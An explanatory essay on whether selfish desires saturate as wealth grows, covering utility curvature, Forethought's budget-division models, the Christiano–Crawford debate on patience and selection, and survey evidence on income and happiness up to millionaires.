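# Do self-interested desires saturate once material needs are met?

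## What it would mean for selfish desires to saturate

A desire is saturated when more resources would not satisfy it any further. For example, once a few glasses of water have quenched a person's thirst, more water doesn't help. Economists usually call this "satiation", and they have long disagreed over whether a person's wants as a whole can be satiated. The disagreement also matters outside economics, because some arguments about the long-term future assume that whoever controls vast resources could satisfy all their selfish desires with a small part of them and have the rest free for other purposes.

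The example of a person who owns a galaxy, meaning they decide how its matter and energy are used, is useful for asking how much one person's desires can absorb. The owner need not be very rich. *If the stars were given out today*, an online calculation, divides about 2 × 10²¹ reachable stars among living people in proportion to their wealth, which gives roughly 4.4 million stars per dollar. At that rate, a person with a net worth of about $22,500 would get a galaxy of 100 billion stars. *On Owning Galaxies* disputes that human property rights would outlast the arrival of superintelligent AI, but the example is useful even if they would not.

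Meeting the owner's material needs would take almost none of the galaxy's resources. These needs are the things that keep a human body alive, healthy and comfortable: food, water, shelter, warmth, medicine, and the energy and labour that supply them. A body runs on about 100 watts. Even if the owner used as much energy as all of humanity uses now, about 2 × 10¹³ watts, that would be about one part in twenty trillion of the output of a single star like the Sun.

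The list of needs does grow over time. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, an essay replying to a published scenario of the future, points out that rich countries mostly ended death by famine and plague and then faced other deaths of poverty, from rationed medication or homelessness. Even so, meeting a longer list of needs for one ordinary lifetime would use very little of a galaxy's resources. How much more the galaxy's owner would use depends on what they want next. The same essay argues that returns to luxuries diminish steeply, while the number of years a person can live grows almost in proportion to the resources they hold. An owner who wants mansions would therefore leave nearly all of the galaxy unused, while one who wants to live for as long as physics allows might use all of it.

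### Four claims behind one word

Someone who says that selfish desires saturate may be claiming any of four things about a person whose budget keeps growing:

- The person's felt well-being stops rising.
- The person stops wanting more for themselves.
- The person stops spending more on themselves.
- The person's selfish spending becomes a tiny share of the budget.

These differ even in a simple example. Suppose the owner starts with 100 stars and later acquires a million, and the only selfish pleasure available is a private garden, as large as the owner likes.

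Suppose a person's budget grows from 100 stars to a million, and a garden of ten stars already gives all the pleasure a garden can give. If the owner keeps wanting a bigger garden and always spends half the budget on it, spending rises from 50 stars to 500,000 and the share stays the same, even though felt well-being has stopped rising. Now suppose instead that the owner is content with ten stars and never asks for more, though a garden of a thousand would bring more joy. Wanting and spending have both stopped rising, and the garden's share of the budget falls from 10 per cent to a thousandth of one per cent, while well-being remains below its maximum.

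Spending also doesn't always show whether someone's desires are satisfied. An owner may want a rare tree that its keeper refuses to sell, and spend nothing more because they want nothing else. Another may want only to keep the ten-star garden as it is, while the cost of guarding it rises every year.

The share of the budget spent on a desire does not measure how far that desire has saturated. If an owner's garden takes up 10 stars when the owner has 100, and 1,000 when the owner has a million, its share has fallen from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But the garden has grown a hundredfold, and the owner may have wanted and enjoyed all of that growth. If another owner with a million stars wants exactly 600,000 stars' worth of garden and would refuse one more, that desire has saturated completely at 60 per cent of the budget.

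Strictly speaking, selfish desires saturate only when people stop wanting more for themselves. The arguments about the long-term future require only that selfish spending become a small share of the budget. If selfish spending stops rising at some level while the budget grows without limit, that share must shrink towards zero. But the share can also shrink while selfish spending rises forever, so a shrinking share doesn't show that spending will level off. These claims also require different evidence. Happiness surveys provide evidence about feeling and a billionaire's accounts provide evidence about spending, but neither measures wanting directly.

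*The Effects of Consumer Bliss on Welfare Economics* (Barnett, 1973) illustrates saturation with an economy of two people and one good, taken from the economist David Gale. Mr A owns the entire stock but wants only a fixed amount, less than the whole. Mr B owns nothing and could always use more. Mr A consumes all he wants and disposes of the rest, because Mr B has nothing to offer him in exchange. Mr A's desire and spending stop at the same point, but the example doesn't specify what share of the stock he wants, which could be 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

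Economists in many fields assume that every consumer is insatiable, which rules out Mr A. Barnett thought this a strong assumption, since it implies that nobody in the United States would have enough if given half the nation's wealth. His argument rests on common sense rather than a finding, and it concerns the goods a person could buy in 1973.

### Marginal utility and its curvature

Economists represent satisfaction as a number called utility. Marginal utility is the satisfaction added by one more unit of resources, and it diminishes when each further unit adds less than the one before. The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey gave an early example in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), which asked how much of its income a nation should save. On his invented scale, a family with an income of £150 a year has a utility of 2, which rises to 3 at £200, 7 at £2,000 and 8 at £5,000.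 Going from 2 to 3 takes an extra £50 a year, while going from 7 to 8 takes an extra £3,000. The scale ends at 8, the highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which Ramsey called Bliss.

As resources grow, enjoyment might reach its maximum at some finite sum, as it does at £5,000 in the illustration. It might instead approach a limit without ever reaching it, or rise without limit. Ramsey dismissed the last possibility in a sentence, on the ground that economic causes alone could never yield more than a finite rate of enjoyment. Utility is bounded above in the first two cases, meaning there is a number it never exceeds, and unbounded in the third. The desire saturates only in the first case, because in the second, more resources always add a little more enjoyment.

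Bliss is a rate of enjoyment, so a person could live at Bliss every year and still want resources for more years. Such desires can be linear, meaning that twice the resources bring twice the satisfaction at any scale. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in the future will aim at what is good, finds nothing incoherent in linear selfish desires. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own more and more galaxies, as a coin collector wants more coins.

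Between the linear desire and the saturated one lies a family of curves that economists use constantly, isoelastic utility:

u(x) = x^(1−η) / (1−η), with u(x) = ln x when η = 1

Here x is spending and η (eta) is the curvature. Marginal utility is x^(−η), so η determines how fast it falls as spending rises. Doubling spending multiplies marginal utility by 2^(−η). At η = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the natural logarithm, ln x, replaces it, because the formula approaches ln x, apart from an added constant, as η approaches 1. The constant does not matter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) explains, adding any number to a utility scale, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves it equally useful. For the same reason, the negative values the formula gives when η is above 1 do not mean misery.

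| η | u(x) | Effect on marginal utility of doubling x | Utility gained from x = 1 to 100 | Utility gained from x = 100 to 10,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | none | 99 | 9,900 | none |
| 0.5 | 2√x | falls to 71% | 18 | 180 | none |
| 1 | ln x | falls to 50% | 4.6 | 4.6 | none |
| 2 | −1/x | falls to 25% | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0 |

With an η of 0.5, the value of extra spending falls slowly. Quadrupling spending doubles utility, and an owner who keeps 1 per cent of the galaxy for selfish use gets a tenth of the utility that the whole would give. With an η of 1, every doubling of spending adds the same amount of utility. Fewer than 37 doublings separate a single star from the whole galaxy, and the last doubling, which adds 50 billion stars, gives as much utility as going from one star to two. An η of 2 is close to what most people mean by having enough. Utility then has a ceiling,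 and spending ten times the starting level closes 90 per cent of the gap to it, while spending a hundred times that level closes 99 per cent.

Utility has a ceiling only when η exceeds 1. The exponent 1−η is then negative, so x^(1−η) shrinks towards zero as spending grows, and utility rises towards zero from below without ever reaching it. When η is 1 or less, utility grows without limit, though slowly at η = 1, where it is logarithmic. Economists often use values at or near 1. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of values from the economics of climate change, William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern each chose 1 and William Cline chose 1.5. These values express an ethical judgement about how to weigh consumption across generations, so they are poor evidence of how much any one person wants to consume.

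Knowing whether utility is bounded is also not enough to tell whether selfish desires will saturate in practice. The curve u(x) = x/(x+K), with K set at a billion stars, never exceeds 1. But an owner who goes from ten million stars to twenty million nearly doubles their utility, because the curve is almost straight at that scale. Its curvature, η, is close to 0 for small holdings, reaches 1 at a billion stars and approaches 2 far beyond that. A bounded desire can therefore behave like a linear one over every budget its holder will ever have, and an η measured at household incomes may not apply to someone who owns a galaxy. Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, but a person with logarithmic selfish tastes may still spend only a tiny share of their budget on them if they also value something whose returns fall more slowly.

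### Where self-interest ends

A self-interested desire is for the holder's own life, standing, possessions or family line, not the good of others in general. Forethought notes in passing that people care far more about escaping hunger themselves than about sparing others from it. This suggests a rough test, in which a desire counts as self-interested if replacing the person who benefits with a stranger would leave it unsatisfied.

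The desire to provide for one's children is the most common hard case. It counts as self-interested here, although parents give up a great deal for their children and "selfish" sounds like the wrong word. A parent who sets aside a thousand stars for a daughter would not be content to see them go to a stranger's equally deserving daughter, so the desire fails the test. If providing for descendants counted as generosity, the claim that selfish spending stays small would be true partly by definition, even if one family had taken the whole galaxy.

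Saturation is harder to assess for fame after death, because the dead feel nothing. Felt well-being cannot saturate if the person will never feel the desire satisfied, so only wanting, spending and the share apply. Forethought imagines a person who wants ever more shrines to their own image while knowing that the shrines benefit nobody else. This desire is self-interested because its object is the person's own standing. A scientist's desire to have a discovery put to use, under whatever name, is not self-interested. Neither is a believer's desire to spread a creed for its own sake, and spending on it counts as impartial in the broad sense that the reasons for it are not self-interested.

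A digital mind, one that runs on a computer, could be duplicated, and the owner of a galaxy might want a great many copies of themselves. Philosophers disagree over whether an exact copy of a person is that same person. If it is, the copy's pleasures belong to the owner; if not, the copy is more like a twin or a child. On either view, an owner who insists on 2,000 blissful copies of themselves, and would not accept 2,000 equally blissful strangers instead, has a self-interested desire. An owner who wants many happy minds to exist, and copies their own because it is convenient, has an impartial one. Both might fill the galaxy with the same minds, so their spending alone would not show which kind of desire they had.

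## The argument that selfish wants will take only a small share

Almost everyone wants some things for themselves and other things for reasons that have little to do with themselves, such as an end to malaria or the survival of a forest. If a person's selfish wants weaken faster than their other wants as they get richer, then once they are rich enough, they should end up spending nearly all their money on the other wants. According to this argument, selfish wants would then take only a small share of the future's resources.

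Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill state the argument briefly in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Most people have both self-interested desires and desires to do good for others.
2. The marginal utility of spending on oneself falls quickly. The marginal utility of spending on others falls more slowly, and may not fall at all.
3. People spend each further unit of resources where it adds the most satisfaction.
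4. Once AI has automated the economy, the controllers, meaning the people who decide how a large share of resources is used, will be millions or even billions of times richer than people today.
5. Controllers will therefore spend almost everything on others, even if they care about others only weakly.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't state the third step, but their formula depends on it. They write a person's utility as U(x, y) = f(x) + y, where x is spending on oneself, y is spending on others, and f is a curve that keeps flattening. Each unit of x adds less utility than the one before, while each unit of y always adds 1. Someone who starts out poor spends on themselves until another unit would add less than 1, then spends every further unit on others. The selfish share then shrinks as wealth grows, as it did for the owner who was content with a ten-star garden.

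The argument only requires the marginal utility of spending on oneself to fall below that of spending on others, which can happen without selfish desire saturating. But diminishing marginal utility doesn't guarantee this. Suppose spending x on oneself gives utility 2x + √x, and each unit spent on others gives 2. Each additional unit spent on oneself then adds less than the last but always more than 2, so the person never gives anything away, however wealthy they are.

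Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay about things that many people want for moral reasons, gives two arguments for why the desire to help others would flatten more slowly than selfish desires. One comes from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares futures with different numbers of people. Among views that meet some standard technical conditions, the value of doing good here is independent of how much good exists in distant galaxies only if value grows in proportion to the number of people at a given level of well-being.

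The other argument applies even to someone who thinks that goodness as a whole has diminishing returns. If the universe already holds a vast amount of good that this person cannot affect, their own contribution covers only a tiny stretch of a smooth curve, and that stretch is almost straight. The same reasoning does not apply to their own comfort, because they start with almost none, where the curve bends most. This is a reason to expect returns to diminish faster for selfish desires than for altruistic ones, though it covers only selfish desires that resemble comfort.

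### Which desire takes the budget

Moorhouse and MacAskill say the argument is good, but that it supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. They think most resources will go to whichever desire diminishes most slowly, which may be a selfish one.

The rule follows from a little algebra. Suppose that selfish spending x has the marginal utility x^(−η) of the isoelastic curves, and that impartial spending g has marginal utility w·g^(−ε). Here w is the weight the person gives to impartial spending and ε (epsilon) is its curvature. A person who spends each dollar where it adds most will end up with the two marginal utilities equal, which gives

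x = (g^ε / w)^(1/η)

Selfish spending therefore grows in proportion to g^(ε/η). If ε is smaller than η, selfish spending grows more slowly than impartial spending and its share shrinks towards zero. If ε is larger than η, the impartial share shrinks instead. The weight, however small, only affects how rich the person must become before the pattern shows. If η is 1, ε is 0.5 and the weight is one millionth, the person spends more than half their money on themselves until their wealth reaches $2 trillion, and the selfish share falls to 1 per cent only at about $10 quadrillion.

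People have many selfish desires, and a single one that stays linear is enough to change the result. A controller might want no more food, houses or travel after spending modest sums, but still want ever more years of life, ever more copies of themselves, or larger works of art than a rival has. Whether it makes sense to care about copies, and how much rivals would spend against each other, are separate questions. If a controller has one linear selfish desire and one linear impartial desire, the one with the greater weight takes everything left after the smaller wants are met, however much wealth there is.

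Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the desire that diminishes most slowly might be ideological, such as a wish to spread a particular creed, rather than a wish to do what is actually good. That matters a lot to their question of whether the future will be good, but less here, because spending on a creed for its own sake counts as impartial.

They also think that people may be harder to satisfy once they are very rich than they seem today. If people bargained over resources now, many would get most of what they want from goods with steeply diminishing returns. Once they were very rich, each would care mainly about the one good they want without limit, and a share of the resources would no longer come close to satisfying them.

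Their rough guess about how common such wants would be counts against the argument. If 1 person in N has altruistic preferences, they guess that altruists would make up about 10 in N of the people with approximately linear preferences of any kind. If N is 100, altruists would be 1 per cent of everyone and 10 per cent of people with linear wants, and the other 90 per cent would have other linear wants, selfish or ideological. They also note that billionaires give away only about 6 per cent of the income their wealth could yield. They conclude that a larger share of resources will probably go to altruistic ends than today, but that the argument is not a strong reason to expect most resources to go there.

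### Patience in place of saturation

Selfish spending could also become a small share of the total if selfish people ended up with few of the resources, even if their selfish desires didn't diminish. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for something close to this in *Why might the future be good?* (2013).

Christiano first argues that evolution doesn't favour selfishness as such. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves both need to survive, gather resources and defend them, so they will behave much alike until they spend those resources. Animals don't plan this way because they follow short-range drives and because reproduction passes on a parent's values poorly. Human organisations have trouble passing on their values too, since new staff bring their own. Christiano expects these limits to weaken if people can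 build machines or organisations that plan far ahead and can determine their successors' values.

Selection would then favour patience. Investors who wait earn more than those who spend now, and people who care about the distant future may have more children or use their political influence to shape it. Suppose two fortunes start out equal, but one grows at 4 per cent a year and the other at 2 per cent because its owner spends more. After 500 years the first is about 16,000 times as large as the second. The impatient owner may still have an unlimited appetite for luxury, but now holds only a tiny share of the combined wealth. Christiano concludes that preferences about "what happens to me" will eventually die off, at least if "me" has a narrow meaning.

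This is a large qualification, because a person who expects to live for a million years, or who regards future copies as themselves, can be both perfectly patient and perfectly selfish. Moorhouse and MacAskill also make this point, and add that if people settle the major decisions soon, patient investors' wealth won't have time to outgrow everyone else's.

Christiano also remarks that people rarely want to spend a significant fraction of civilisation's resources on themselves, and that their concern tends to widen once their basic needs are met. These remarks resemble the claim that selfish desires saturate, but the argument from patience doesn't depend on them. Christiano says he bases the remarks mostly on academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

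In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) replies to Christiano. He restates the argument as a contest between people who care about the long term and people who do not, because he finds it much less plausible as a contest between altruists and egoists. Restated this way, the argument has little to do with selfishness, since a selfish person can also care about the long term.

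Crawford then models the contest with an equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a group's share of the population grows when it spreads faster than average. In one case, patient people with values like Christiano's start as 1 per cent of the population and spread 50 per cent faster than everyone else. They make up 10 per cent within five years and 60 per cent within ten. In another case, Crawford adds fanatics who care just as much about the future but have very different aims. The fanatics start at 0.2 per cent and spread 20 per cent faster than the group with values like Christiano's. That group's share rises to just over 20 per cent and then falls, while the fanatics' share keeps rising.

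Crawford has religious and political extremists in mind, but the arithmetic would be the same for a family that wanted only to enlarge its own holdings. The rates of spread are invented, and Crawford says that nobody has a principled way to choose them. He also argues that patient altruists might lose even without fanatics, because they may hesitate when they recognize how uncertain they are about the consequences of drastic action and about which values they would hold after more thought. A ruler who cares only about the next few years may not hesitate, and can still reshape institutions in lasting ways.

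Trade could also sort people by their desires. In its 2026 essay, Forethought expects people whose desires all have diminishing returns to end up controlling few resources. A person who needs only a modest amount has no reason to trade guaranteed resources near Earth for a chance at much larger ones far away, which aliens might already occupy. People with linear desires would accept that gamble, and so would come to own most of what lies far away. If this is right, many people's selfish desires could saturate, but people whose desires do not saturate, whether selfish or impartial, would still own most resources.

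### One ruler and ten billion citizens

Forethought also works through how people might actually divide a budget. In its example each person has the utility

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

Here x is spending on "basics", which are food, shelter and luxuries for the person's biological body. y is spending on "self-sims", such as simulations of oneself. g is total spending on "consensium", an invented word for whatever everyone values in common, perhaps new civilisations full of flourishing people. Nobody cares about anyone else's basics or self-sims. Each good costs $1 a unit and the world has $100 trillion to spend. Forethought chose these numbers only for illustration.

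The marginal utility of basics is 1/(2√x), which falls from 0.05 at $100 of spending to 0.025 at $400. A dollar of simulations always adds 0.025, so simulations are the better purchase beyond $400. A sole ruler with the whole $100 trillion therefore spends $400 on basics and the rest on simulations of themselves. They spend nothing on consensium, because a dollar of simulations is worth five billion times as much to them.

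The ruler's bodily wants take $4 in every trillion, as the argument about diminishing returns predicts. But if the simulations count as selfish, the ruler's selfish share is 100 per cent.

If the same wealth were divided equally among ten billion people, each would have $10,000. Each would also spend $400 on basics and the other $9,600 on simulations. Basics would then take $4 trillion, or 4 per cent of all spending, compared with $400 under the ruler. Each person's desires have the same shape in both cases, but the ruler has only one body to look after, so the steep part of the ruler's curve ends after $400. Each of the ten billion people needs their own $400 to get through that part, and meeting the ruler's needs doesn't meet theirs.

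One person's wants will therefore saturate sooner than many people's wants on the same total budget. This also happens in smoother cases, where utility isn't linear in any good. Forethought considers selfish utility of the form x^a, with a between 0 and 1. If N people share a given amount of selfish spending, its marginal utility is N^(1−a) times as high as it would be for a single ruler. With a at 0.5 and ten billion people, the factor is 100,000, so the group spends more of the total on selfish goods than the ruler does.

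These results change if all ten billion people can bind each other to contribute, so that whenever one of them gives a dollar the others do too. Each dollar given then brings $10 billion to consensium, which is worth 0.05 to the giver, or twice what a dollar of simulations is worth. Everyone spends $100 on basics, nothing on simulations and the rest on consensium. Selfish spending drops from the whole budget to $1 trillion, or 1 per cent of it, although no one's desires have changed. At least five billion people must take part for giving to be worth as much to each of them as buying simulations, because each values a dollar of simulations five billion times as much as a dollar of consensium.

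### The stopping point

The simulations decide the ruler's case, so it is worth seeing what happens without them. Suppose that the ruler's only other desire is the impartial one, with the same weight of 5 × 10⁻¹² on each dollar. The ruler spends on themselves until the marginal utility of doing so, x^(−η), has fallen to the weight w. That happens at

x* = w^(−1/η)

With an η of 0.5, selfish spending would stop at $4 × 10²², which is 400 million times the ruler's $100 trillion, so the ruler would spend everything on selfish wants. With an η of 1, it would stop at $200 billion, or 0.2 per cent of the ruler's wealth. With an η of 2, it would stop at about $450,000, roughly the price of an ordinary American house, and the rest of the ruler's wealth would go to impartial ends.

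Nobody knows what the weight would be. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that people value their personal projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio is a few billion. The sums below are what a ruler with $100 trillion would keep under several weights.

| Weight on a dollar of impartial spending | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
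| One thousandth | $1 million | $1,000 | $32 |
| One millionth | $1 trillion (1%) | $1 million | $1,000 |
| 5 × 10⁻¹² | everything | $200 billion (0.2%) | $450,000 |

The share a ruler gives away depends on the combination of curvature and weight. At an η of 0.5, raising the weight from 5 × 10⁻¹² to one millionth increases that share from nothing to 99 per cent. At an η of 2, the same change has little effect, because the ruler was already giving away almost everything.

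The effect of the weight also depends on the comparison used to set it. In the formula, w measures a dollar of impartial spending against a dollar spent on oneself by someone living on $1. If the comparison is instead with a dollar spent by someone living on $10,000, which is closer to how a person might think about it, every stopping point rises ten-thousandfold. At an η of 2 the ruler keeps $4.5 billion, still a tiny share. At an η of 1 the stopping point is $2 quadrillion, twenty times the ruler's wealth, so the ruler keeps everything. Saying that someone cares a trillionth as much about strangers as about themselves therefore means little without specifying how much the person in the comparison lives on.

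The argument is stronger for the owner of a galaxy, because the amount at which selfish spending stops is fixed however large the budget. On the crude assumption that wealth grows in proportion to energy, the output of a single star, twenty trillion times what humanity uses now, would be worth about $2 × 10²⁷ on the scale of the example. Even the ruler with an η of 0.5 would then keep only one part in 50,000. But this holds only if the impartial desire stays linear over that whole range and no selfish desire does.

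### When wealth changes nothing

Some people may not behave like this. Forethought also considers people who spend fixed fractions of their resources on personal and shared goods, regardless of price. It thinks this matches how people spend today, since people who learn that a charity achieves far more per dollar than they thought very rarely give a much larger share of their income.

Economists write such preferences as a product, x^a · g^b. A person who maximises this product spends the fraction a/(a+b) on themselves at every level of wealth, so their selfish spending keeps growing as they get richer. Someone who gives away 3 per cent of $10,000 would also give away 3 per cent of $100 trillion and spend the other $97 trillion on themselves. Forethought points out that the same pattern can come from a bargain inside one person, between a part that cares only about personal goods and a part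 that cares only about shared ones. Each part has a claim on the budget, so neither can take all of it just because its wants diminish more slowly.

The bargain gives a fixed split only when the two parts' desires have the same form. If the selfish part has logarithmic utility and the impartial part has linear utility, the selfish share falls with wealth, but slowly. When the two parts have equal bargaining power, a person with $10,000 spends about 12 per cent on themselves, and a ruler with $100 trillion spends about 3 per cent. If a person instead adds the two utilities together, with a weight of one millionth on the impartial one, the same rise in wealth cuts the selfish share from 100 per cent to one part in a hundred million. How a person combines their desires can therefore matter as much as how fast each one diminishes.

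Real spending might show which of these pictures is closer to the truth. In *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, Matthew Barnett (2023; not the Barnett of the 1973 paper on bliss) argues from spending patterns that people will mostly direct obedient AI systems towards their own consumption. He cites 2019 data in which the median American household put 3.1 per cent of its spending into gifts and charity. He adds that people today are many times richer than their ancestors of a few centuries ago but still spend mainly on themselves, their families and their friends.

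In the comments below Barnett's post, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often writes about the long-term future, asked him to picture selfish consumption a million years from now. Dai tended to think that selfish desires would be "fairly easily satiated" once everyone was much richer, and that moral values, which can absorb resources without limit, would then dominate spending. He allowed that this might only be a failure of imagination. Barnett replied that he found it very unclear whether selfish preferences could be satiated. Humans have grown much richer, but he did not think it obvious that they had become more altruistic by measures such as the fraction of income they give to charity. He suspected that he and Dai really disagreed about how closely the future will resemble the past.

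Barnett's evidence is weaker against Dai than it first appears. If people switch to impartial spending at $200 billion, as in the example with an η of 1, then a rise in household income from $1,000 to $50,000 should leave them as selfish as before. Dai made much the same reply in a later exchange, saying that most people had not yet run out of selfish things to buy. But if so, ordinary household budgets cannot support Dai's view either. And people who give a few per cent at ordinary incomes seem closer to giving a fixed share than to keeping everything up to a threshold and giving away the rest.

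Dai asked the other side to explain why people who each owned a significant part of a solar system couldn't meet 99 per cent of their selfish desires with less than 1 per cent of their resources. He said a plausible story about what they would buy might change his mind. Status symbols were one worry, but he tended to treat them as separate from selfish consumption. However, a desire for one's own standing is self-interested, so status symbols are part of the answer to his question.

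## Whether well-being stops rising with income

Household budgets show only what people buy, but researchers can also ask people how they feel. If selfish desires saturated at an income that some people already exceed, those people would feel no better than people who earn just that much. Psychologists and economists have looked for such an income for decades and still disagree about whether it exists.

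Researchers measure well-being in two ways. Experienced well-being is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment. Life evaluation is how a person judges their life as a whole when they stop to think about it. Someone might rate their life more highly after a promotion but feel no happier on an ordinary afternoon, so one measure could level off while the other kept rising.

### The plateau at $75,000

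Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 answers that US residents gave to a daily Gallup survey in 2008 and 2009. Interviewers measured emotion with yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether the person had felt a lot of enjoyment, sadness or stress. They measured life evaluation by asking people to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

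Emotional well-being improved with income only up to a point. People in households with more than $120,000 a year reported no more enjoyment and no less sadness than those in households with $90,000 to $120,000. Kahneman and Deaton inferred that the improvement had ended somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000, and the well-known figure of $75,000 is the midpoint of that band. Ladder ratings kept rising, by about 0.23 of a step from the $60,000 to $90,000 band to the next one, and by another 0.23 from there to the top band.

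The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth suspected that the yes-or-no questions had produced the plateau, because a person who has answered "yes" to a question about enjoyment can't report enjoying life more. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), he pointed out that in the studies that found a plateau, over 70 per cent of the poorest people's answers about positive feelings were at the top of the scale. At higher incomes, well over 80 per cent were.

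His own study used a phone app that interrupted people at random moments and asked how they felt right then, on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". He collected 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed American adults, and only 5.5 per cent were at the top of the scale. Average feeling plotted against the logarithm of income formed an almost perfectly straight line, with a slope of 0.109 for incomes up to $80,000 and 0.110 above that. Life satisfaction also rose in a straight line.

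Killingsworth showed that well-being did not plateau at $75,000, but he had little evidence about millionaires and none about anyone richer. Only 1.2 per cent of his sample, about 400 people, had household incomes above $500,000, and he treated them all as having $625,000.

The slope also varies widely between people. Killingsworth asked his participants how important money was to them. The slope was 0.149 among those who rated money one standard deviation more important than average, and 0.035 among those who rated it one standard deviation less important. Some people's feelings may therefore be close to saturated at ordinary incomes, but the people who end up controlling vast resources may well be those who care a lot about money.

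### The least happy fifth

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They suspected that both earlier results were partly right, and that happiness stops rising with income only for an unhappy minority. To test this, they ranked the people in each income group from least to most happy and compared people at the same rank across groups (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023, *Income and emotional well-being*).

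At the 15th percentile, where a person is less happy than 85 per cent of their income group, the slope was 1.90 up to $100,000. Above that it was 0.34, too small to distinguish from zero. At the 30th percentile it hardly changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

Killingsworth and colleagues compared the old Gallup questions to a test for dementia. Most healthy people get a perfect score on such a test, so it measures how impaired a patient is but can't rank healthy people by intelligence. In the same way, the Gallup questions measured degrees of unhappiness, so Kahneman and Deaton had found the income at which money stops relieving it. The miseries that remain above that income may be ones like bereavement, heartbreak and depression.

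If so, the selfish desire to escape the kinds of suffering that money can relieve does saturate at a modest income. Happier people's feelings kept improving with income throughout the range of the data, but the gains were small. The median person in a household with an income of $250,000 was about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the median person in a household with $15,000. Similarly, in Kahneman and Deaton's earlier data, having about four times the income made roughly as much difference to people's emotions as a weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache.

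### Rich and poor countries

Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well‐Being and Income*, used Gallup data from 155 countries to test several economists' claim that income stops mattering to well-being once a country meets its people's basic needs, at somewhere between $8,000 and $25,000 a head. Average life evaluation rose by 0.33 for each unit of the natural logarithm of national income per head, or about 0.23 for every doubling, where one unit of life evaluation is the typical spread of answers within a country. On this logarithmic scale, the slope was somewhat steeper among countries above $15,000 than among those below it.

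Stevenson and Wolfers also compared people within countries. The slope was steeper for households above $15,000 a year than for households below it in 61 of 98 countries, and flatter in the other 37. In an American poll from 2007, all eight people with incomes above $500,000 said they were very happy, but eight people are too small a sample to support a conclusion.

Jebb, Tay and colleagues (2018), in *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world*, reached the opposite conclusion using the same worldwide poll, with answers from more than 1.7 million people. They fitted flexible curves that could bend at several incomes and looked for the point where each curve stopped rising. Worldwide, life evaluation levelled off at $95,000 and feelings at $60,000 to $75,000. The point for life evaluation varied from $35,000 in Latin America to $125,000 in Australia and New Zealand. Above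 the worldwide point, life evaluation fell slightly, from 7.58 to 7.40 on the ladder. Ray, in *Being Too Rich Can Hurt Your Chances at Happiness*, reports that the researchers suspected the long hours and heavy responsibilities that come with high incomes caused the fall, not the money itself.

These two results conflict less than they seem to. Stevenson and Wolfers tested for a break at incomes of up to $25,000 and found none, while the plateaus Jebb and colleagues found were all at higher incomes. When Stevenson and Wolfers plotted separate curves for the 25 most populous countries, they also left out the richest tenth of each population, where a high plateau would appear.

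Unlike Kahneman and Deaton, Jebb and colleagues divided each household's income by the square root of the number of people in it, so a family of four needed $190,000 a year to count as having $95,000. By that measure, many families in Kahneman and Deaton's top income band would have fallen below the $95,000 plateau, which may explain why ladder scores kept rising with income in their data.

The evidence for the plateau is weak because only 12,800 people, about 1 per cent of those in the worldwide analysis, were above it. Jebb and colleagues also chose how flexible to make each curve by looking at plots, and simplified any that followed a few points too closely. Their results are better evidence that life evaluation rises slowly above $95,000 than that it stops rising for good.

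### Millionaires

Killingsworth's 2024 paper *Money and Happiness* extended his research to higher incomes by comparing his sample of American workers with wealthy people from older surveys. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where he works, low earners rated their life satisfaction just above 4 out of 7, while the wealthy groups averaged close to 6. The gap between the wealthy and people earning $70,000 to $80,000 was nearly three times the gap between those middle earners and low earners. Killingsworth concluded that well-being keeps rising far beyond $500,000 a year, but in CBS News' *Yes, money can buy happiness*, he said it was "hard to say" whether it plateaus at some higher level.

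His millionaires almost certainly come from a study that found very little difference in happiness between richer and poorer millionaires. The Independent's *Money can really buy you happiness, especially if you’re a billionaire* (2024) traces them to a 2018 study in 17 countries and a 1985 survey of people on the Forbes list of the richest Americans. Money's *Rich People Really Are Happier Than the Rest of Us* puts their number at about 2,200. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 2,129 millionaires in 17 countries on a 7-point scale, and the 1985 survey covered 49 people, for a total of 2,178, which is close to Money's figure.

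Donnelly and colleagues also surveyed a second sample of 2,026 millionaires, who answered on a 10-point scale. The average scores in both samples barely change with wealth.

| Net worth, first sample | Satisfaction (1–7) | Net worth, second sample | Happiness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5–2.9 million | 5.79 | $1–1.9 million | 7.81 |
| $3–7.9 million | 5.81 | $2–4.9 million | 7.87 |
| $8–14.9 million | 5.97 | $5–9.9 million | 7.72 |
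| $15 million or more | 5.84 | $10 million or more | 8.03 |

After adjusting for age, sex, marriage, country and other differences, Donnelly and colleagues found a small but clear advantage in well-being only for people with $8 million to $14.9 million in the first sample and $10 million or more in the second. The source of the money mattered about as much as the amount, and the country people lived in mattered much more than either. In the first sample, millionaires who had earned all their wealth scored 5.88, and those who had inherited or married into all of it scored 5.66.

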